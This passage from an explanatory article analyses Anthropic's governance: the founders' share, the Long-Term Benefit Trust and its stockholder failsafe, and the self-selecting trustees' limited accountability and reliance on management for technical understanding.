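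Hadfield told TheWrap that stability was a key aim of Anthropic's design. The founders' share adds to that stability because investors who care only about profit can't outvote them. Without it, such investors could buy enough shares once Anthropic lists to start voting out directors or campaigning for changes to the trust. Legal 500 notes that founders who try to add this sort of control long after listing can end up in court, as Cloudflare's founders have.

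Shareholders may not lose much by accepting founder control. Lichtenberg cites data from Jay Ritter, a finance professor, on American technology companies that have gone public since 1980. Shares in companies with more than one class of stock beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while shares in companies with a single class fell 2.4 points behind. This does not prove that unequal votes improve results, because strong companies can more easily persuade investors to accept them. The data also measure only returns to investors, not harm to anyone else.

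The founders' share protects the trust from public investors but makes it more dependent on the founders. That works well if the founders are the people most committed to safety. But if they come to believe that Anthropic must release a risky model before a competitor does, the trust would be checking the same people whose votes could help weaken it. Mowshowitz argues that the prospectus already plays down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

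Anthropic has some good reason to keep the trust flexible. Nobody had tried quite this structure before, and in 2023 the company called it an experiment that it was not yet ready to recommend to others. If the trustees became incompetent or pursued some private cause, a trust that nobody could change would leave a very powerful company under their control permanently. But stockholders can also use the failsafe to remove a trust that is working well. A company could reduce that risk by requiring an outside body, such as a court, to find that the trustees had failed in their duties before stockholders could override them.

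### Trustees who choose one another

The trust makes a majority of directors accountable to someone other than the shareholders, but hardly anyone can hold the trustees to account. The trustees elect their own successors, so the first five, whom Anthropic's board selected, had a lasting influence on who came later. The Foundation's board also elects its own members. People who choose their own colleagues may prefer those they get along with, and neither customers nor the public can vote out trustees or Foundation directors.

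The trustees' one-year terms could make disagreement harder, because a trustee who wanted to replace a director against the other trustees' wishes might be out of office within a year. A single long term, like those at the European Central Bank, would give trustees more freedom to disagree.

Anthropic can influence the trustees without threatening them, because several have demanding jobs elsewhere and all of them need its managers to explain what its models can do. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Trustees of that kind may be very good at noticing a conflict of interest or a dishonest executive, but less able to tell when a reassuring test result is wrong. They could hire their own technical advisers, but would need a budget that the company's managers could not cut.

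Neither body has publicly used its strongest power against its company. Anthropic's trust is not known to have removed a director over safety or to have had a dispute with the company's founders, and the Foundation has not publicly replaced the for-profit company's board over safety, even after the Hugging Face attack. That could mean the directors were doing what the appointing bodies wanted, or that neither body was prepared to act against them. Managers may also behave more carefully because they know the power exists, but outsiders cannot observe how often that happens.
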